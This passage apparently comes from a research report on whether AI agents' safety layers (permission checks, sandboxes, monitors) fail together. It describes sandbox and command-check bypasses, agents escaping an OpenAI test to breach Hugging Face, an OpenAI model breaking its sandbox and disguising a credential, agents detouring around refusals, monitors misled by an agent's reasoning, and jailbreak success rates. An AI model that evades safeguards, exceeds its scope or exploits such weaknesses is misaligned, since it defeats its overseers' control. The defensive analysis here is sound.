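When one team builds the tool code, permission checks and sandboxes, all three can share the same assumptions, configuration files, software libraries and credentials. They are ordinary software, so they can't share an error that a model learned in training.

Nobody seems to have published a miss correlation (φ) for tool code, permissions and sandboxes. Yang measured only rules and model monitors, and found only one earlier study of a stack, which covered jailbreak defences. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it "a key unanswered question" whether an agent's protection layers fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

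The evidence therefore comes from design analysis and incident reports. Design analysis can show that one fault would defeat two layers, and an incident report can show that one did, but neither shows how often this happens. Incident reports rarely cover actions that a layer stopped, so they show every layer failing almost every time, whatever the value of φ.

Counts of known faults have a similar problem. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass coding agents' command checks. Of these, 113 were for a single open-source agent. An advisory records that a fault exists, but not how many harmful actions got through or how often another layer stopped them.

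### A common threat model

When one team builds the tool code, permissions and sandbox, all three share its threat model, the team's account of what could go wrong. If the team overlooks a route to harm, it may leave that route open in every layer. For example, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line agents that check file paths in one tool but not in another. When the file tool refuses to write to a protected location, the agent can make the same write through the shell.

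Commey traces many known exploits to the mistaken assumption that an approved name leads to the expected target. For example, a check approves a file path, and a later step follows a symbolic link at that path to a different file. Commey finds this mistake in the handling of paths, program arguments, repository settings, files that other programs run later, and human approvals. In one disclosed case, six coding assistants wrote through a link to a file in the user's home directory, and their approval dialogs showed only the link's name. The path check and the person approving the write could both fail because neither had the real destination.

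Knowing about the mistake doesn't reliably prevent it. Commey built a system specifically to close these gaps and then found eight flaws in it, seven of them of the same kind. This is some of the best evidence that one designer's faults cluster, although Commey was more likely to find that kind of fault because he was testing for it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a related assumption in three places: software checks a permission, a file or a tool's description once and then trusts it indefinitely, even though it can change.

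Separate teams can make the same assumption too. Li gave the command checkers of eight coding agents 55 commands that used only permitted inspection programs to write files or start other programs. Six checkers allowed between 39 and 47 of the commands, and the other two allowed nine and 20. Most of the teams had apparently treated a program that normally displays data as safe, whatever its arguments.

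We can't calculate φ from Li's totals because they don't show which commands any two products both allowed. But two checkers that each allow at least 39 of the 55 commands must both miss at least 23 of the same commands. A sandbox doesn't depend on the same assumption as the checkers, because it restricts what the process can change regardless of the program's name. The read-only sandbox in OpenAI's Codex, tested alone, prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases.

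### Shared configuration, parsers and proxies

A team can also connect layers by making them use the same configuration. In Claude Code, for example, a saved host approval opens both the web-fetch tool and the sandbox's proxy. Commey's system does this on a larger scale, translating one policy into both the rules for the agent's requests and the sandbox for every program those requests start.

The two layers can't have conflicting rules about which files to protect, but a rule missing from one is missing from both. The default policy has 26 path rules and allows any path in the project folder that matches none of them, so neither layer would protect a password file there with an unusual name. Commey reduces this dependence by making the sandbox stricter than the policy in some respects. For example, programs in the sandbox have no network access and can't start other programs.

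Several checks can also depend on one parser, the software that splits a command's text into its parts. Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, has a deny list, 15 guards for particular programs and a check on file paths, all of which use the same parsed command. Li found a defect in the parser library that can hide a second command from all these checks at once, causing a common-mode failure. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, uses the same library, and the defect also gets past its explicit deny rules.

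Mistral Vibe had allowed only 0.9% of 968 attack commands, so a low miss rate on a broad test didn't rule out one fault that defeats every check at once. Li reported the defect to the affected developers in November 2026 and withheld the input that triggers it.

A proxy, which relays network traffic, can create a similar dependency. Anthropic routes tool calls in Claude Code and Claude Cowork through proxies that enforce network and file policy and can also inspect results before the model reads them. A call that bypasses such a proxy could escape both the policy enforcement and the inspection. This follows from the design, and Anthropic doesn't report such an incident.

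### Authority to waive the sandbox

Codex provides the closest thing to a measured dependency between a permission check and a sandbox. In the version Li tested, a command that fully matches the user's allow rules also runs without the sandbox, even if the user has selected read-only mode. The effect on the 55 commands is large:

| Arrangement in Codex | Harmful commands that get through |
|---|---|
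| Read-only sandbox alone | 0 of 55 |
| Permission check alone | 39 of 55 |
| Both, if the sandbox always applied | 0 of 55 |
| Both, as Codex combines them | 39 of 55 |

Li derived the last figure from the permission check's verdicts and confirmed the behaviour in ten live runs, none of which started the sandbox. This is a cascade, because the check's mistake removes the layer that would have contained it. One layer never misses when measured separately, so multiplying the miss rates gives zero and φ between the layers is undefined. Neither would reveal the cascade.

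The 55 commands deliberately exploit permitted programs, so 39 of 55 does not represent the rate in ordinary use. The same arrangement let through 20 of a broader set of 968 attack commands. Still, a user who adds allow rules to avoid repeated prompts for apparently harmless programs also removes the sandbox from those programs.

An allow rule can also override a correct warning from another part of the same product. In Qwen Code, a built-in check detects a command nested inside another and prompts the user for approval. Li found that a matching allow rule for the outer command changes that "ask" to "allow", so the user isn't prompted.

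In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic warns that "a persuasive injected prompt or a fatigued approval click" can get this process to run something outside the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork had no such process, but when its virtual machine failed during startup, the whole product was unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the code's access to files and networks.

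Anthropic also moved local connectors, which link the agent to other software, out of the virtual machine. Some had to run outside it anyway to reach local databases. The virtual machine therefore no longer confines actions the agent takes through these connectors, and administrators now decide which ones to trust.

A trusted program that acts for the sandboxed agent creates the same weakness. In the earlier experiment by Singh and Srinivasa, a program outside the sandbox sent any request that the permission check approved. They repeated the test with two existing products, the SafeAgents guard and the OpenShell sandbox. Without the guard or sandbox, 10 of 12 attack runs caused harm. With the sandbox alone, none of 12 did. When the guard and sandbox were combined and an outside program could send approved requests, two of seven valid runs caused harm, and five more runs had no valid result.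 These samples are very small, but the leak occurred even without the simple rules used in the original experiment.

### Shared credentials and one model provider

When one layer fails, it can expose credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, that give the agent access to another layer. A sandbox might contain an agent well until the agent obtains a token that also gives it control of the sandbox's network rules or the monitor's settings. Claude Cowork reduces this risk by keeping the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and giving the machine a limited token for each session.

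Stored credentials can let a failure in one layer spread to another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents that had broken into OpenAI's internal systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool. The tool still raised the alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion, so this is evidence of a possible path between layers, not of a joint failure.

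Using one model provider for both the agent and its monitor can also correlate their failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that failures correlate when one model family builds, defends and tests software. It relies partly on the Knight and Leveson experiment and the later test by Nogueira and colleagues, and it applies their findings to a new setting without measuring the correlation there.

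If the agent and the monitor use the same provider, it can also change both models on the same day, perhaps without telling the developer, or an outage can make both unavailable. An outage is harmless if the product blocks every action until the monitor returns, but dangerous if the agent comes back first and the product treats a missing verdict as approval. Singh and Srinivasa ran their agent and their monitor on the same local model, and the monitor failed to return a readable verdict in 12 of 18 reviews. The guard blocked those actions, so the failures caused inconvenience but let no unreviewed action through.

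### Four failures in Anthropic's products

Anthropic's account from May 2026 of how it contains its agents includes four cases that show why shared causes need careful classification.

| Case | Safeguard that should have helped | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code processed project settings before the user trusted the folder | The trust prompt | Single-layer failure |
| A deceived employee gave the agent a malicious prompt | The agent's training, the monitor and any approval prompt | Common cause |
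| Claude Cowork uploaded files through an approved address | The network allowlist | Single-layer failure |
| Claude Cowork's isolation hid activity from security software | The company's security monitoring | Closest to a cascade |

The settings problem arose because Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings before asking the developer whether to trust the folder. An attacker could put a command in those settings, and Claude Code would run it at startup. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three faults in which code ran before the user had consented. Anthropic fixed each one by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

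All three faults came from the same mistake, trusting local files too early. But they all bypassed the same prompt, and Anthropic names no other layer that covered startup, so they don't count as several layers failing together. They do suggest that when a layer has one fault, it is worth checking that layer for repeats of the same mistake.

The phishing exercise is the clearest example of a common cause, because Anthropic's model-level defences all relied on the user's intentions, and the user had been deceived. The agent's 24 thefts in 25 trials all came from one prompt, so they don't show how often the defences would all miss phishing in general. None of the thefts involved a network boundary failing.

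In the approved-address case, the network proxy allowed an upload to Anthropic's own servers because its allowlist had been too broad from the start. The agent's mistake did not cause the proxy's. The virtual machine and file limits worked as configured, but only the proxy could have stopped the upload. Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as granting access to every function available at that address. Its new proxy accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so an attacker's account key no longer works.

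The security-monitoring case doesn't quite fit the standard definition of a cascade, because no component failed first. The virtual machine isolated the agent as intended, which also prevented the host computer's security software from inspecting anything the agent did inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is different from live monitoring. Multiplying the two safeguards' separately measured miss rates would wrongly count the monitoring as if it worked inside the virtual machine.

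Only one of these four cases clearly shows one cause defeating several layers. Anthropic chose the cases for what its engineers learned from them, so they can't be used to estimate how often agent failures have a common cause. They show that a team that designs several layers can introduce several faults without making the layers fail together.

### Custom components and widely used ones

Anthropic also observes that widely used components, such as hypervisors (which run virtual machines) and gVisor (which isolates containers), held up in all of these products. The flaws appeared in its own additions, including a custom network proxy that failed. This makes sense because attackers and researchers have tested the widely used components for years, while new code has had much less scrutiny.

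Selection effects weaken the comparison. Before launching its chat product's code tool, Anthropic focused its review on the new parts, so it was more likely to find flaws there. Components that last long enough to become standard have also had many of their early faults fixed. The custom parts also had a harder task. A hypervisor separates two machines, but Cowork's proxy had to distinguish a user's upload to Anthropic from an attacker's upload to the same address.

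Widely used components also failed in 2026. OpenAI's test agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial service for storing software packages, and a known flaw in the Linux kernel. The parser defect in Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI came from a shared library. Replacing a custom component with a standard one may therefore remove an inexperienced team's mistakes but expose the product to flaws it shares with every other product that uses the component.

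### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe several safeguards, but some of them weren't active:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation of each agent's machine | Two agents gained control of the machine underneath |
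| Block on internet access | It refused a direct attempt, but agents got around it through the package service |
| Separation between agents | Agents exchanged messages through the package service |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | OpenAI did not run it on these tests |
| Safeguards from OpenAI's products | OpenAI left them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Security alerts | An early alert did not stop the test, and a later one led to the discovery |

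The package service was a common cause of failure because it gave agents a way around both the internet block and the separation between agents. OpenAI let agents use it to install software, and it had internet access. Many workloads also used the same credential for it. Breaking out of the isolated machine was a different failure. Agents didn't need it to reach the internet, because they had already done so through the service a day earlier.

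OpenAI had taken the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route it knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents found another route the next day. The repair removed a root cause but not the coupling factor, because supposedly isolated agents could still reach a service with internet access.

A monitor that isn't running misses every action, so the missing monitors' failure isn't evidence of what they would have caught. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. The company now calls for multiple independent controls for each security objective, but these events can't show how independent its existing monitor would have been.

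Anthropic's incidents involved fewer layers. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which models attacked real organisations because a misconfiguration had left internet access open. An outside partner had built the environments, and neither company noticed the open connection. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and nobody was monitoring the tests in real time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", meaning the configuration of the environment.

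These are therefore single-layer failures, even though the same misunderstanding affected several tests. The misunderstanding may also have weakened the models' own restraint. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, so the mistake that left real systems reachable also gave the models a reason to treat those systems as simulated.

Anthropic later found that this was at most a partial explanation. In follow-up tests, one model, Claude Mythos 5, did not meaningfully change its actions when given stronger signs that the environment was real, until the evidence was unambiguous. The later assessment also added a fourth incident, bringing the number of test runs involved to seven, all in environments from the same partner. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

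The investigation also found that an agent and its monitor could fail together. When Anthropic ran newer monitors on records of the three original incidents, it found that those reading the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. A monitor that relies on an agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake even if the two were trained differently. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour reliably.

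Even these unusually detailed reports don't give the number of harmful actions that each layer had a chance to stop, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had harmed outside organisations, or about one in 23,500. But the search missed some transcripts with internet access, and most of the runs may have had no open connection.

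### Shared dependencies in Claude Code

A developer can still trace shared dependencies without knowing their failure rates. The table below lists them for Claude Code with auto mode and the sandbox turned on, based on Anthropic's documentation and its accounts of the product. A dash means those sources describe no direct dependency.

| Shared dependency | Tool code | Permission check | Model monitor | Sandbox |
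|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's judgement | — | The user writes allow rules | It may treat the user's words as consent | The user can approve new hosts |
| An allow rule for a command | — | It allows the command | It doesn't receive the command if the rule is narrow | A failed command can run again outside |
| A saved host approval | — | It allows web fetches to the host | — | It allows shell connections to the host |
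| The main Claude Code program | It carries out requests | It applies the rules | It receives actions to review | The program decides when to use it |
| Anthropic's threat model | Anthropic designed the checks | Anthropic designed the rule system | Anthropic designed the instructions | Anthropic configured standard components |
| Claude models | — | — | It comes from the agent's model family | — |

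How much each row matters depends on the action. In some cases, one old allow rule can defeat the permission check, the monitor and the sandbox. Suppose the agent tries to publish an internal report with `gh gist create --public report.md`, and the user once saved a narrow allow rule for `gh gist create`. Tool code can't stop the upload, because the command is well formed. The permission check allows it under the saved rule, so the monitor never receives it. If the sandbox blocks the connection, the same rule can let the agent repeat the command outside the sandbox, unless the user has disabled such retries.

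Without that rule, the monitor can compare the public upload with the user's request, and the sandbox can block the connection if GitHub isn't an approved host. Both layers still depend on the user's judgement, but in different ways. If the monitor mistakes a vague message for consent, that doesn't add GitHub to the sandbox's list, so the sandbox can still block the connection.

A calculation with invented rates shows why the old rule deserves attention. Suppose rules like it cover 2% of harmful uploads and defeat all three layers. On the other 98%, the permission check misses 20%, the monitor misses 17% and the sandbox misses 10%, independently. The joint miss rate is:

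0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.17 × 0.10 ≈ 2.3%

Testing each layer separately on all the uploads would give miss rates of 21.6%, 18.7% and 11.8%. Multiplying those gives a joint miss rate of 0.5%, but the true rate is 2.3%. Halving the monitor's miss rate on the other 98% of uploads could take a lot of work and would lower the true joint rate only to 2.2%. Deleting the old rules would lower it to about 0.3%, if the layers then missed the remaining 2% of uploads as rarely and as independently as the rest.

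## What changes when an attacker searches for a shared weakness?

In the Claude Code example, an old allow rule covers 2% of harmful uploads and defeats three layers at once, which gives a joint miss rate of 2.3%. That figure assumes a fixed mix of harmful uploads. An attacker who learned of the rule would send only uploads it covers, and all of them would get through, even though the layers had not changed.

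### Who chooses the cases

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks as they do to accidents. Some security engineers doubt this because attackers know what they are doing. But the system's owner still doesn't know when the next successful attack will come or what form it will take, and the attacker doesn't know exactly where the system is weak, so both have to reason under uncertainty.

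Their equation for two intrusion detectors has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's formula for two programs. Write P(x) for the probability that the next attack is x, and θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) for the chances that detectors A and B miss it. Then:

P(both miss) = the sum over all attacks x of P(x)·θ_A(x)·θ_B(x)

For pumps and radar programs, P(x) comes from the environment, and engineers can estimate it from experience. In security, attackers control P(x), and they can change it once they learn what the layers have in common.

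Suppose 98% of the harmful actions in a test are ordinary and 2% are awkward. Each of two layers misses 5% of the ordinary actions and 80% of the awkward ones, and the layers fail independently within each kind.

| Harmful actions | Each layer misses | Both miss | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test's mix | 6.5% | 1.5% | 0.18 |
| Ordinary actions only | 5% | 0.25% | 0 |
| Awkward actions only | 80% | 64% | 0 |

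An attacker who sends only awkward actions raises the joint miss rate from 1.5% to 64%, while φ falls to zero. Even a perfectly measured low φ therefore does not show that the safeguards will hold against someone who can change the mix of actions.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. In the example, that would reveal the 64%, which no mix of the two types can exceed. But this approach covers only the types of attack that someone has thought to test.

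Redundancy helps most when an attacker has to defeat each copy separately. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the 13 root servers that support the internet's naming system. If each server has a different password, guessing all of them takes 13 times as much work as guessing one. If the servers share a software flaw, an attacker who has exploited it on one server can attack the other 12 with little extra effort.

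When safeguards all miss the same action by chance, the failure usually affects only that action, but an attacker who discovers a shared weakness can use it repeatedly until someone fixes it.

### Fixed tests and repeated attempts

An agent can resist every attack in a fixed test and still be vulnerable to one outside it. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside evaluation of Claude Opus 5 in auto mode recorded no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. In August 2026, a security researcher published an attack that was not in that set and worked in three or four of every five runs. Willison (2026) agreed with the researcher that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox with restricted network access.

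*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested another limit that, like a sandbox, doesn't rely on recognising attacks. It proved that untrusted text could not authorise an action in its system, and all 12 attempts to break that limit failed. Twelve failed attempts would be weak evidence alone, but the proof covers every input as long as the software meets its assumptions. A second defence, which depended on how the model handled text, became modestly less effective when attackers adapted to it.

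Attackers can gain a lot just by trying again. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared one fixed prompt per harmful request with an attacker allowed ten attempts. Their layered defence combines two kinds of added instruction with a check in which the model reviews its own answer. The figures are the share of 300 harmful requests that succeeded:

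| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Instruction to treat the request as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, there was no real difference between the two single defences against fixed prompts, but when the attacker had ten attempts, one defence let through almost twice as many requests as the other.

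Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 requests, the fixed prompts defeated the layered defence on 11, an attacker who never saw the model's replies on 41, and an attacker who saw them on 48. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The actual rate was 45%, which is what we would expect if some requests are much harder than others.

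Bayoumi and colleagues also conclude that the two single defences fail on largely the same requests on Qwen, because 73% of the requests that defeated the data instruction also defeated the reminder. But the reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so the overlap would be about 60% even if the failures were independent. These figures imply a φ of only about 0.3. The attacker also worked on each defence separately, so the overlap doesn't show whether a single message would get past both.

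### Separate attacks, shared messages and the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that researchers often confuse:

- **Separate attacks:** whether the same harmful requests can get past each layer when the attacker writes new messages for each one.
- **Shared messages:** whether the layers miss the same message.
- **The whole stack:** which requests get through when the attacker works against all the layers together.

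The success rates of attacks on each safeguard alone don't determine how often those attacks also beat the other safeguard, or how often an attacker can beat both together. Suppose one crude filter blocks long messages, another blocks short ones, and an attacker has ten harmful requests that can be written at any length. The attacker gets all ten past the first filter by writing each in 20 words, and past the second by writing each in 200. We then try all 20 successful messages on both filters, and finally let the attacker work against the pair.

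| First filter blocks | Second filter blocks | Requests that get past each filter separately | Messages that get past both | Requests that get past the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 words | Over 100 words | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Over 100 words | Under 50 words | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Over 50 words | Under 100 words | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

The separate attacks give the same result in every row. In the middle row, no message written for one filter gets past the other, but a 75-word message gets past both. In the last row, no message can get past both filters.

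The formula that combines two miss rates with φ applies to shared messages. A developer facing attackers needs to know what gets past the whole stack, and can find out only by having someone attack it.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards around a chat model. Six were two text filters, two probes that read the model's internal activity, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that compares answers to altered copies of a request. The seventh was a guard model, a separate language model trained to detect harmful requests and answers. They attacked each safeguard three times on the same 100 harmful requests.

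In the separate attacks, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs without the guard model. The highest φ was only 0.026 above the 0.62 between repeat attacks on the undefended model, and that gap is smaller than the variation among the repeats. Holding request difficulty constant lowered the average φ by 71%, from 0.59 to 0.17. The safeguards clearly did not fail independently, but no pair of methods stood out.

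Pairs that included the guard model had a φ between 0.01 and 0.11, mainly because the guard model let through only 3% of attacks, which keeps φ low however much the pair's failures overlap.

That 3% did not hold up under a different attack, which got 19% of requests past the guard model with about a thirtieth as many attempts. The same attack succeeded on only 22% of requests with no safeguard at all, so the guard model made little visible difference to it. The ranking of the safeguards also changed:

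| Safeguard | Success rate of first attack | Success rate of second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

A developer who ran only the first attack would keep the guard model and discard the system prompt, which was the best safeguard against the second attack. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ also fell under the second attack, to between 0.03 and 0.33. Part of that drop reflects how rarely the second attack succeeded, since φ between repeats on the undefended model fell too, to 0.30. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that φ means little without a description of the attacker and the target model.

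In the test on shared messages, four of the seven safeguards, including the two that blocked nothing, left the model's answer unchanged for nearly all of the 800 messages. On a second, more cautious target model, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 messages, but the φ between outcomes with the probe and outcomes with no defence was 0.97. Nearly everything the probe blocked would have failed anyway, so a safeguard can block most attacks and still add very little protection.

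Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked whole stacks. They compared the results with a prediction from the separate attacks, which counts a request as getting through only if it had got past every layer:

| Stack | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |

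They attribute the gaps between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers, but chance could explain much of them. Each attack on the undefended model succeeded on 74% of requests. With a φ of 0.62 between their outcomes, two attacks would both succeed on about 67%. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore have a predicted rate of 67% and a measured rate of 74%, almost exactly the figures for the two probes. The prediction is still too optimistic for a developer to rely on, but the gap is only weak evidence that the layers undermined each other.

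Interactions explain the false refusals much better. When the seven safeguards were tested separately on 100 harmless requests, at least one caused a refusal on 60% of them. If their false refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81%, so the overlap should have reduced unnecessary refusals. But the full stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that the model had not refused with any single safeguard. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads, and together they could make it refuse requests that it would answer with either one alone. Even without the guard model, the stack refused 82% of harmless requests while letting 57% of attacks succeed.

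These numbers shouldn't be applied to current agents. Both target models date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters, and the attacks were single chat messages, with no permission checks or sandboxes. An automated grader decided which attacks had succeeded. A human reviewer often disagreed with it on difficult cases, but using the reviewer's labels did not change the conclusion about φ. Yang measured safeguards for agents' actions, but without an attacker who adapted to them, so neither study provides a φ for an agent's layers under attack.

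### When a blocked agent resembles an attacker

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, makes an honest mistake, follows instructions planted by an attacker, or pursues a goal of its own. An attacker who plants instructions can search for a weakness in the safeguards, but an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared resource that the agent took for a test copy, involves no search. A fixed set of real mistakes is therefore a reasonable way to test safeguards against honest mistakes. Overeager agents are harder to classify, because how they respond to a refusal depends on how persistent they are.

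OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models would stop when they reached a sandbox limit, but a newer model, built to work for long periods, often kept trying. In one case, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could publish a result on GitHub, although its user had told it to post only to Slack. In another, a scanner blocked it from using a credential, so it disguised the credential. The model was choosing its next action in response to a safeguard, as an attacker would, though OpenAI doesn't report that it wanted to cause harm.

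The Hugging Face incident involved the same kind of search on a much larger scale. According to OpenAI, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents mainly aimed to satisfy an automated scorer, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that the activity was out of scope. Once one agent had found a weakness, hundreds could use it, much as Littlewood and Strigini expected of human intruders.

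Most refusals don't lead to a search like this. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, tested nine models in 43 scenarios where the software refused an action but a second tool could achieve the same result. Seven models got around the refusal in 3–30% of runs. When the refusal included a well-meant hint about how to continue, such as the name of another tool, the range rose to 46–100%. These agents were following advice or using an obvious alternative, and the main tests offered only one. Developers can include such detours in a fixed test, but they can't list everything a persistent agent might find in several days.

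The number of attempts therefore matters even if the agent has no hostile aim. When Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic stops the session after three consecutive refusals or 20 in total. If each new attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, an agent would succeed about 3% of the time within three attempts and 18% within 20. With no limit, it would eventually succeed. A limit on each session also does less to contain agents that share what they learn, because new sessions can build on earlier ones.

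## What makes safeguards less likely to fail together?

Limiting an agent's attempts does not remove the weaknesses its safeguards share. Developers have five main ways to reduce those shared weaknesses, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Change | Best evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another model developer | Pairs of monitors that judged the same agent actions | 1.26 to 1.44 equivalent layers across developers, 1.22 to 1.32 within one |
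| Another kind of mechanism | A rule layer and a monitor on the same actions | 1.86 to 2.09 equivalent layers, but much more overlap on another team's data |
| Another team | Votes among three separately written programs | On average, 4 to 13 times fewer failures than one program |
| Another source of information | Twelve small monitors of payment requests | Monitors that read the same source failed together more often, while sharing a model family made no clear difference |
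| No shared dependency | Codex with and without the rule that waives its sandbox | 39 of 55 harmful commands got through with the waiver, none if the sandbox always applied |

Where safeguards share a dependency, removing it can have the largest effect. This is also the easiest change to check, because a developer can find an old allow rule or a shared credential by reading the configuration, delete it and rerun the test. The next best change is to use safeguards that work by different mechanisms. Yang advises developers to choose layers by mechanism and then measure the assembled stack, because correlations between pairs of layers don't predict what the whole stack lets through.

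The evidence on separate teams is harder to interpret. According to Bishop, a vote among three of the NASA programs still failed a quarter as often as a single program on average, and a tenth of the groups of three cut failures by 20% or less. In a later flight control experiment, the average improvement was 13-fold. These experiments all used separate teams, so they can't show how much the separation helped.

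Separate teams also can't correct a mistake in the specification they all receive. In one reactor protection project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of the same program, and every fault that later tests found came from omissions or ambiguities in the specification. But five of the seven faults appeared in only one version, because the teams had interpreted the text differently.

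Yang cites two earlier studies, by Bishop and colleagues and by Gashi and colleagues, that measured the gain from running several antivirus engines on the same inputs. Antivirus engines are separate products that do the same job, so they resemble several model monitors more closely than they resemble a monitor and a sandbox.

### Six kinds of diversity

Nuclear engineers have a more detailed vocabulary for how two safeguards can differ. Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), divides diversity into six types, and each has a counterpart around an agent:

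| Type | In a reactor | Around an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analogue and digital shutdown circuits | A rule layer and a model monitor |
| Equipment | Computers with different processor designs | An agent and a monitor that run on different developers' models |
| Function | Control rods and boron, which both slow the reaction | A check that refuses deletions, and backups that the agent can't delete |
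| People | Systems from different companies | A sandbox policy from an outside security firm |
| Signal | Pressure and neutron readings | One check of the command's text and another of the files that actually changed |
| Software | Programs with different algorithms | One path check that resolves links, and another that opens each folder in turn and refuses links |

Preckshot also ranks the factors within each type by how much they should help. For equipment, a fundamentally different design from the same manufacturer ranks above the same design from a different manufacturer. Yang's results follow the same order. Adding a rule layer to a monitor helped more than adding another company's monitor.

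Different suppliers may sell the same equipment. Preckshot warns that two companies can sell the same circuit board under their own labels. Google and Writer may have done this with one language model.

Programming language ranks last among the software factors, and Bishop found little connection between language and shared faults. The coding agents made the same geometry mistake in Pascal, Python and Rust, which fits that ranking. Rewriting a path check in another language therefore adds little diversity if the new version follows the same steps.

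The rankings are based on engineering judgement, and the six types overlap. A later NRC method turns them into a score, but NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) notes that nobody has benchmarked it and tells reviewers not to rely on it alone. Preckshot also separates diversity from quality. An organisation with little experience of reactor protection may think differently from the original designers and still make basic errors they would have avoided.

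### Limiting what an agent can do

Some designs restrict an agent without having to recognise an attack. CaMeL, for example, has the agent act through restricted code and checks the agent's permissions before each tool call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes another system, called FIDES. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and tracks who may read it. When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the agent only the variable's name. The agent can still forward the email by passing the variable to another tool.

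Sometimes the agent needs to know what the email says, for example whether it asks for a meeting. A second model with no tools can read the text and return only "yes" or "no", so the attacker can influence at most one bit of the agent's plan. If the agent reads the full text itself, FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions from then on.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in emails, web pages and other data. 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded without its policy checks and none with them. The zero is partly due to the setup, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted whenever any attack in the benchmark used it, and a developer labeling real data has no list of the fields attacks will use.

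The policy checks make the agent less useful. With no attacks present, adding them to the simple agent cut its success rate on the benchmark's Slack tasks from 93% to 20%. FIDES recovers some of that loss by hiding untrusted text. With the checks on, it completed 8% more tasks on average than the simple agent. Costa and colleagues report that hiding the text itself lowers success by 6.3%, but their results for the four kinds of task show drops of 11.5 to 33.8 percentage points.

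FIDES and Claude Code's monitor also both trust the user. If an employee is tricked into pasting in a malicious prompt, FIDES treats it as a trusted instruction. A rule about who may read the cloud credentials could still block the theft, but only if somebody had labelled the credentials file as secret.

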